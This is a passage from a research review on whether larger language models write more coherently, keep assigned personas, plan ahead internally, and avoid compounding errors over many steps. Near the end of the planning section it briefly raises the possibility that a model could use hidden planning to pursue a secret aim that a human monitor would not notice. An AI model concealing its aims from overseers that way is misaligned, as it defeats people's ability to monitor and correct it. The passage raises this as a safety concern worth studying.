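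Among the open models in this test, extra size brought no visible gain. Qwen3-32B made 0.54 errors per 10,000 words, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 0.56, and Ring-1T, with about a trillion parameters, made 0.54. But the models differed in more than total size. The 235-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-32B does, and the models also had different post-training. So a high total parameter count doesn't guarantee a consistent story, but this test doesn't show whether size would help if everything else were equal.

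The number of errors grew roughly in line with the length of the story. *ConWriter* (2026) found that errors per word also usually rise with length, though not for every model. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), most models met length requests below about 10,000 tokens reasonably well but fell increasingly short on longer ones. The notable exception had only 8 billion parameters, but its developers had trained it specifically for long writing. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews a comparison in which human stories were less predictable and more cohesive than those of the models.

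### Keeping a character over a hundred turns

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on size because it compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families in long conversations. The families were Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion), and the study also included Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Lestat and HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten evenly spaced points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut, and another language model rated the answers.

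All the models drifted out of character, and drifted faster when users asked for practical help. This happened even though the longest dialogues stayed well within the amount of text each model could process.

Larger models lost less fidelity between the first round and the last, though losses were significant even in the largest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a regression that coded size in three steps: the smaller model in each family, the larger one, and Gemini. A positive coefficient means that fidelity held up better in larger models. The coefficient was 13.76 (95% confidence interval 5.37 to 22.15) for fidelity during the dialogue and 17.90 (12.86 to 22.95) for questions specific to the character.

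These coefficients don't measure how much each extra billion parameters helps, because the top step is a closed model of unknown size, and the larger Qwen3 model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, fewer than the smaller one. Still, long conversations appear to benefit from larger models in the range of 4 to 49 billion parameters, where short prose has little room to improve.

The models' answers remained readable as they drifted from their assigned characters. The answers became more like those the same models gave with no character assigned, and the difference in wording between the two shrank by about 41%. For example, a tutor told to teach only by asking questions might start giving clear, correct answers instead. The models returned to the default assistant that post-training had produced, which fits the simulator view, and larger models did so more slowly.

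## Do larger models plan ahead?

A model can write coherent text without looking ahead, because each token only has to fit the words already there. But some words depend on words that come later. An English speaker who says "an" rather than "a" has usually chosen the next word already, and a poet who needs a rhyme has to choose earlier words that lead to it. Researchers use such cases to look for planning inside a model that isn't visible in its output. Plans that a model writes out on request, such as a list of moves that solves a puzzle, are easier to check, but they draw on different abilities.

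### What counts as planning inside a model

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this hidden planning, which they call latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce the word at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to the target and make it fit.

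A model can meet the condition for forward planning without meeting the one for backward planning. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" before it writes "is", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because a model can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital.

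Earlier studies mostly looked for plans with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a later word from the model's internal state. Hanna and Ameisen argue that a correct prediction is not enough to show that the model plans. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model needs no plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

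To illustrate the problem, Hanna and Ameisen had each model read the first sentence of a children's story and add a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe of the model's state at the token just before it began writing predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines how often a classifier's guesses are right with how many cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1.) They then replaced the whole internal state at that token with the state from another story that had led to a different animal. If the state held a plan, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

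The sentences also gave little indication of which animal was coming. In one, a "small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but that description fits many animals. The experiment shows that a good probe score is weak evidence of planning. It doesn't rule out planning, because a plan spread over several tokens of the prompt could have survived the replacement.

### Writing "an" because "accountant" comes next

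In Hanna and Ameisen's main test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to produce "an" before it reaches the noun. The prompt starts with a worked example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to show that the answer should be an article and a noun. The set has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and only 105 of the answers need "an". This imbalance is useful because "a" is also much more common in English, so a model that ignores the coming noun will tend to write "a" every time.

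The test covered five post-trained Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest also wrote "a" in every case that called for "an". The share of "an" cases that a model got right rose smoothly through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% only at 14 billion.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, the models generally produced the expected noun more than 60% of the time, and those above 4 billion parameters did so more than 80% of the time. The smaller models could therefore often predict the noun, but they lacked a way for the coming noun to affect the article.

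To find out how the larger models choose, Hanna and Ameisen replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a second network that has learned to imitate that part. The numbers inside an ordinary layer are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder does roughly the same calculation with 163,840 features, of which only a few are active on any given text, and ideally each feature responds to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens that it makes more probable. They then calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. The result is a map of the calculation, called a circuit. (The map treats the model's attention, the mechanism that brings information forward from earlier tokens, as fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has on where the model attends.)

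In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting are active at the word "is", before the model has written either word of the answer. These features activate others that raise the probability of "an" as the next token. Planning features like these contribute only a small share of the total influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because much of the model's computation goes into recognising that the next word must be an article, whichever one it is.

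A map of influences could be misleading, so the researchers also changed the features directly. On examples that a model had got right, they set its planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. On examples it had got wrong, they raised the features to five times their usual strength, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change made much difference when the answer needed "a", which a model can produce by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help, but boosting the planning features helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models have a working link from noun to article that they often fail to use.

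Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features happen to resemble the model's representation of "an" and so raise its probability directly. When they boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, most of the benefit disappeared, so the route through the "say an" features matters. They also found the same kind of planning in sentences that end "there is 1 dog left". This is evidence against the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, because the verb and the number in those sentences hardly form one word.

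The difference between sizes seems to be partly how often the planning features become active. The smallest models rarely have any active. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have far fewer active when they fail on "an" than when they succeed, while the 14-billion-parameter model has many active in both cases.

The size at which the ability appears depends on the task. In the task with numbers, a model reads that there were two cats and one went away, and must continue with "is" rather than "are". The 8-billion-parameter model was already perfect at this. In a Spanish version, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the coming noun, even the largest models got "la" right less than 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features. They suggest that Qwen models may simply be weaker in Spanish. Chinese measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", depend on the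 noun that follows. Swapping in the planning features for a different noun changed the measure word to match in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, though this experiment used only ten sentences.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models are clearly better at this very short-range planning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models were trained partly using the larger ones.

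### Rhyming couplets

An article comes just before its noun, so the "accountant" test measures planning over only a very short distance. A rhyme gives a model a target that is usually a whole line away.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, which comes from Anthropic's study of its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both the end of the line and the words leading up to it changed, which satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But this evidence rests on a small number of examples, outsiders can't reproduce it, and Anthropic doesn't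 publish the model's size. It shows that a language model can plan a line, but not whether size is the reason.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines that a larger Qwen model wrote. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a proper rhyme, or about 80% counting near rhymes such as "craze" and "page". Smaller models rhymed less often.

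The circuits suggest that these models mostly choose the rhyme when they reach it. One couplet begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It writes most of the second line with little planning. Towards the end, features that mark the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brings forward features for the sound of "stayed", which then favour words such as "laid". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on couplets the models had rhymed successfully. Suppressing the features for the approaching line ending cut rhyming to below 20% in every model except the smallest, for which they give no such figure, and the lines stayed fluent.

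To test whether the sound features at the end of the first line might still be a plan, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and amplified those from a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair rate given that they rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention. So the larger models do plan forward.

If the models also planned backward, the middle of the line should change to suit the new rhyme. It did change, and in the two largest models it changed more than random variation in sampling would explain, but the new wording suited the new rhyme no better than the original had. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word of each line and having the model supply one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme about as often after its original wording as after the altered wording.

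Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model contained features for a specific word, such as "night", that became active shortly before the word appeared. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the "night" features in a plain children's story, a sentence in which a girl saw a cat and started to follow it became one in which she saw the cat "in the night". The added words "in the" prepare for "night" specifically. Larger models adapted the preceding words in this way more often, but even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of attempts produced the intended word in a coherent sentence adapted to it.

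### Results from other model families

Maar and colleagues found planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both base and post-trained, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Their method needs no transcoders. They average a model's internal state over many lines that end in one sound, then subtract the average for lines that end in another. Adding a multiple of this difference to the state at a single token pushes the model from one rhyme to the other.

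In one example, the first line ends with "reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B normally favoured ending the next line with "enduring every trick", but when Maar and colleagues pushed it towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain". The push produced the new rhyme about as often as each model normally rhymed, except in the models that were worst at rhyming.

Maar and colleagues measured backward planning by taking a model's second line, deleting the last word, and asking the same model to fill it in without seeing the first line. If the model had chosen the line's earlier words to lead to a particular sound, those words should still suggest that sound. In all 23 models, the new word had the right sound more often than chance. In question answering, when they pushed a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the end of a question, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often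 before it reached the noun. This pattern also appeared in every model, including those with 1 billion parameters.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found that their smallest models never wrote "an" and that their models' couplets showed little backward planning. Differences in the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reliably chooses the right article, while Maar and colleagues tested whether changing its internal state shifts the choice at all. Maar and colleagues also used easy questions, screened with small models, and included worked examples with both "a" and "an" in each prompt. For couplets, they hid the first line from the model, so even a slight bias in the wording could show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still copy its rhyme from the first line, which would tend to hide a slight bias.

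On this reading, the word a small model is going to write slightly influences the words before it, and in larger models this influence is stronger and more reliable. That fits Maar and colleagues' own results, where every planning measure tended to rise with model size. The measures also rose with post-training at a given size, so increasing model size isn't the only way to get more planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) warn against inferring planning from a probe. They studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at the line break. The largest models in every family held clear information about the coming rhyme at that point. Ma and Rui then compared this probe with one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage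 points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. In a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", they replaced the model's state at one token with the state from a version ending in "fear". The table shows the share of completions that rhymed with the substituted word.

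| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
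| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing the state at the last word in effect changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so a high figure there need not reflect a plan. The increase in Qwen3 may only mean that larger models are better at rhyming. The line break is more informative, because any rhyme information there is something the model has computed and carried forward. Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the information at the line break. In that model, the influence moved from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers, and five attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) accounted for nearly all of the transfer. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself, although in the larger ones the rhyme could also be decoded at the line break.

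Ma and Rui used only five pairs of words, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 7% is too large for that to matter much. The pattern doesn't follow size. Llama 3 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B but doesn't depend on the line break. Maar and colleagues found a similar effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than the Gemma 3 12B model that lacks it. Something about how Google designed or trained these models must matter as well.

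A model may still have a plan even if the line break holds no information about the rhyme. If the model keeps using the rhyme word, that word can still affect the middle of the next line, and Maar and colleagues' test with the first line hidden suggests that this happens in many models. Ma and Rui's results show only where a model keeps its information about the rhyme.

### Why planning might develop late

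Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the target and also learn, separately for each kind of sentence, how that target should affect the words before it. A model probably learns easier ways of lowering the loss first, and a small model may then have no capacity left for planning.

Hanna and Ameisen add a suggestion from earlier work that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan. Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token from the real text so far, whatever the model itself would have written. Suppose the text reads "she is an accountant" and the model gives "an" a low probability. It incurs a loss on that token, but training supplies "an" anyway, and the model predicts "accountant" from the correct text. When the model is in use, nothing corrects it. Once it has written "a", it must either produce "a accountant" or find another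 noun. Models that train on their own output, as some do in reinforcement learning, have to deal with such mistakes, so they expect these models to face more pressure to plan.

Teacher forcing can weaken the pressure to plan but can't remove it, because anticipating the noun still lowers the loss on the article. Base models provide some evidence of this. On the "accountant" task, Qwen-3 base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters had higher recall of "an" than the post-trained versions, so prediction alone was enough to produce this kind of planning in a large enough model. On the task with numbers, only the post-trained models eventually learned to write "is" reliably, perhaps because post-training includes a lot of mathematics.

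The explanation also fits the weaker results for couplets. Articles occur in almost every sentence, and each has a correct form. Couplets are much rarer, and the benefit of preparing a rhyme is divided among several words that could all have been different. But Hanna and Ameisen present the explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without teacher forcing.

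### Plans written on request

A model that writes out its plan can use each written step when it works on the next one, which latent planning does not allow. The usual test is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges lettered blocks. Under the rules in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the hand can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't take a block that has another on top. If A is on B and the goal is to have B on A, the shortest plan is to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A.

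Four-step plans for the block puzzle are easy, but longer ones are difficult because the model has to keep track of where every block is, and one bad move can make a later one impossible. The puzzle is well suited to telling planning from fluent writing because a program can check every plan exactly by carrying out the moves, so no one has to judge whether a plan merely sounds sensible.

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that became PlanBench. PlanBench includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the block-stacking problems in Blocksworld. It keeps the rules but changes the words, so picking up a block might become "attack". Every problem still has the same solution, so a conventional planning program would do equally well on both versions, while a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks would do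 worse on the disguised one. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes one commonly used Blocksworld set of 600 problems with three to five blocks.

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the benchmark's creators, has also argued on theoretical grounds that a system that spends the same time on every token can't reason properly by itself. Maar and colleagues, who report the argument, reply that models could still plan using simpler rules of thumb, much as people plan what they are about to say. Adding parameters doesn't remove the limit Kambhampati describes, but, as Andreas noted, writing out intermediate steps eases it.

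Verdicts from the early 2020s are now out of date. *Search, Fail, Recover* still describes ordinary models as failing beyond a few blocks, but the papers it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results for newer closed models on four PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the problems without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and Gemini-2.5-flash 74.7%, and both did much better on some tasks than on others. (The standard deviation across tasks was 23 points for GPT-5-mini.)

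The same work tested a system in which models first translate the problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. This raised the scores of GPT-5-mini to 91.6% and Gemini-2.5-flash to 89.7%, but made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash. With the system, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four tasks, but it did much worse without it. A low score can therefore come from how a model handles the problem as posed, and a different procedure can recover much of the loss without adding parameters.

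None of these scores isolates the effect of size, because the models are closed and differ in training. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Goal-Oriented Tasks?* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined size directly, using everyday multi-step tasks such as making a sandwich or repairing a bicycle tire. Larger models did not consistently do better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped considerably in some settings and hurt performance in others. The models tested are now old, so these results are weaker evidence about today's models than about those available in 2024. A fair test would compare several sizes of one open model family, all with the same post-training, on both the plain and the disguised puzzles.

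Reasoning models have a limited advantage over ordinary models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared the two kinds on puzzles of varying complexity, using reasoning models from the period of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models did better at medium complexity, but both kinds failed completely at high complexity. The reasoning models also failed to apply explicit algorithms and reasoned inconsistently across puzzles.

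*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) found a similar limit when o3 used tools to act in 50 simulated Blocksworld scenarios, each with 3 to 20 blocks. The agent handled basic problems but did worse as they became more complex, particularly when some blocks were too large to go on others or when it could see only part of the scene.

These results show a limit for models of that period, and the later PlanBench scores suggest that the limit has moved. The results also don't separate the ability to make a plan from the ability to carry it out. A model can find the right method for a long puzzle and still fail because it makes a mistake while writing out the moves.

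### Whether a planned word is a goal

Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as working out which actions will achieve a goal. In their experiments, the goal is to write "accountant", and that goal comes from the sentence itself. A good predictor of English has to anticipate the noun, so the simulator view also predicts that larger models would do this better.

A model seems to learn to plan separately for each situation in which planning helps prediction, rather than learning a general planning ability that could serve any goal. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose an article and to finish a couplet. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the same model answers questions.

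Hidden planning matters for safety because it could let a model work towards a secret aim without writing anything that a human monitor would notice. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they think the upward trend with size is worth monitoring. They point out that a hidden aim would be harder to find than a planned noun, because it need not lead to any single word that would reveal it. Researchers would have to trace the causes of broader actions, such as making a particular suggestion.

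Written plans are longer, but they don't show whether larger models are more goal-directed either. The person who poses a Blocksworld problem chooses the goal, and the score measures how well the model can plan, not how often it plans without being asked.

A system that pursues a goal should also keep pursuing it when it meets an obstacle. One of Hanna and Ameisen's checks happens to test this on a very small scale. They gave the models the wrong verb in the problems about animals and looked at which number came next. The smaller models still wrote the correct number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much more likely to keep the sentence grammatical by changing the number to fit the verb, so "is" led to "1" even when the right answer was larger.

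## Do larger models stay on course over many steps?

Even with a good plan, a model can fail by making a mistake while carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that larger models complete more steps before their first mistake. Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, the errors of larger models sometimes vary more from one attempt to the next, relative to their total error. Both findings can be true of the same model because the two groups measured different things.

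### How small gains in accuracy lengthen a task

Sinha and colleagues define horizon length as the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake at a chosen success rate. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes H steps with probability p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to the chosen success rate s gives the horizon:

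p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. If the model is right on 99% of steps, ln(p) is −0.01005 and the horizon is about 69 steps. If it is right on 99.9% of steps, the horizon is about 693 steps. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by the same factor at every per-step accuracy, as the last column shows.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
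|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. The illusion in the title is that a model family whose accuracy on a short test rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% seems to be improving less and less, even though its horizon doubles each time. The Interconnects comparison with a thousand-step factory line uses the same arithmetic.

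The formula only converts accuracy into task length. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger models are more accurate and whether accuracy stays constant over a long task.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to test execution alone, so they gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word and had to look up the number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

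In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion answered without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost always right on the first turn, but accuracy then fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would get through about 69 turns without a mistake in half of its runs.

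Larger models in both families lasted for more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink as size increased. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family. The result is still informative because people often attribute the benefits of size to greater knowledge, and this task required no knowledge beyond the list.

One possible explanation for larger models' reliability is that they contain several internal circuits that do the same calculation, so the circuits' errors partly cancel. If so, taking a majority vote over many answers from one smaller model might have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues tried this with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but it helped only slightly and did not make the model as reliable as a larger one.

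When tested on each part of the task separately, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers over many turns and at adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models in the same size range. Inserting blocks of other text disrupted a counter that the model updated at every step far more than it disrupted the model's handling of the individual steps.

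Some of the difference between sizes may come from how well models follow formatting instructions. Sinha and colleagues counted a reply in the wrong format as a mistake, and smaller models made more of these. The rate was around 10% for most models but higher for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote out the sum in its answer instead of giving only the total. Format errors therefore affect the comparison within Qwen3 slightly more than the one within Gemma 3, but they were not the main cause of failure in either family.

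### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy turn by turn. They counted a reply as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't by itself make every later turn wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant.

The decline in accuracy had two likely causes. The conversation grows longer, and models tend to do worse when they have more text to process. It also fills up with the model's own wrong answers, which might make further wrong answers more likely. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the earlier replies are all correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy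 falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, the earlier mistakes are also causing new ones.

Both causes mattered. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, stayed nearly perfect. Yet all of these models got worse as the share of wrong replies in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They found that size did not reduce it, and they suggest that larger models are more susceptible.

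This makes sense for a system that has learned to continue text. A transcript full of wrong sums most plausibly continues with another wrong sum, and a larger model is better at picking up patterns of that kind. On the simulator view, the model has begun to portray someone who is bad at arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors, and they cite earlier work in which larger models' personalities shifted more during a conversation. (Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the opposite for assigned characters, which larger models kept up better.)

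Telling models to check their earlier answers did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows and they collapsed sooner. Deleting old turns worked much better in a test on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. That remedy suits this task because the model needs to remember only the latest total, but many real tasks depend on much earlier events.

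To see whether self-conditioning occurs outside arithmetic, the researchers read annotated records of agents' failures. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled self-conditioning. One agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

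### What written reasoning changes

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently.

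Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to work step by step, still self-conditioned. But their earlier working, including its mistakes, stayed in the conversation, so the comparison can't show whether the training or the cleaner history was responsible.

A different version of the task gave a model many words at once and asked for a single total. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not reach that accuracy with four words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. The two have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. The gap reflects both reinforcement learning and the freedom to write out the working, since ordinary models also handled many more words when they could write out theirs.

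Among closed reasoning models, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, Grok 4 handled 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. The sizes of these 2025 models are unpublished, so the ranking is no evidence of whether larger models handle more words.

A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in one pass, so direct answers might improve with suitable training. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is thought to be harder to do in one pass. Models that answered directly failed to multiply even two matrices, and models again did much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

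The formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, but whether that holds depends on how people set up the task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. With 99% accuracy per step and no correction, it would finish without a mistake about 14% of the time. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each basic operation several times and comparing the answers. The paper presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Repeated sampling like this can lengthen a model's horizon without adding parameters.

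### Whether a model fails in the same way each time

Hägele and colleagues measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Unlike horizon length, this measure therefore distinguishes a model that always makes the same mistake from one that makes a different mistake on each attempt.

This share can rise even as a model improves. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger model has a total error of 0.10, with 0.03 from bias and 0.07 from variance. Both parts are smaller in the larger model, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 70% because bias shrank by a larger proportion than variance.

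On a single question, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error simply because the model is right more often. Suppose a model always chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer, and the error is the squared distance between its choice and the right answer. If it is right in 10% of its attempts, 10% of its error is variance, and if it is right in 90%, 90% is variance. Its few remaining mistakes are departures from what it usually does, so they count as random. Over a whole set of questions, the share can also fall, because questions that a model always answers with the same wrong answer add only to the bias.

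Hägele and colleagues mainly use another version of the measure, based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they report similar trends with squared distances.

### What happens to error-incoherence as models grow

The main test of the effect of size used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched on. The models answered 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. They used this length as a stand-in for difficulty because accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning.

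Larger models did better in every group of questions and improved fastest on the hardest ones. On the easy questions, error-incoherence fell as size increased. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so variance became the larger part of the remaining error. The pattern was similar on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

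Changes in how models answer individual questions may explain part of this. On a hard question, a small model may give the same wrong answer every time, while a larger one may sometimes get it right, which turns bias into variance. On easy questions, a larger model may stop making random slips but still get a few questions wrong every time. Some of those might be errors in the answer key, which Hägele and colleagues assume is correct. We can't tell from their published averages how much of the trend comes from these effects.

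The researchers also tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions again tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. These models weren't trained as reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to write out their working.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The length of a model's reasoning predicted how incoherent its errors were better than the model's size did. Across Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning. For Qwen3, the relationship between reasoning length and incoherence was almost identical at every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

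Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and scattered errors, so difficulty might explain this result. To account for that, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and automated tests check its work. For each repair task, the attempts with more actions varied more in which tests their code passed.

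A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect this is because it gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. When an attempt runs unusually long under a fixed budget, the model may instead have gotten lost.

Combining attempts reduced the variance more reliably. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the answers from E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. This works for questions, but an agent can't average over attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

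### A small model of an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own models to pursue a simple goal, finding the lowest point of a mathematical bowl. The four-dimensional bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional program took small steps downhill from 20,000 random starting points, and the researchers wrote its positions and steps as strings of digits. They then trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step.

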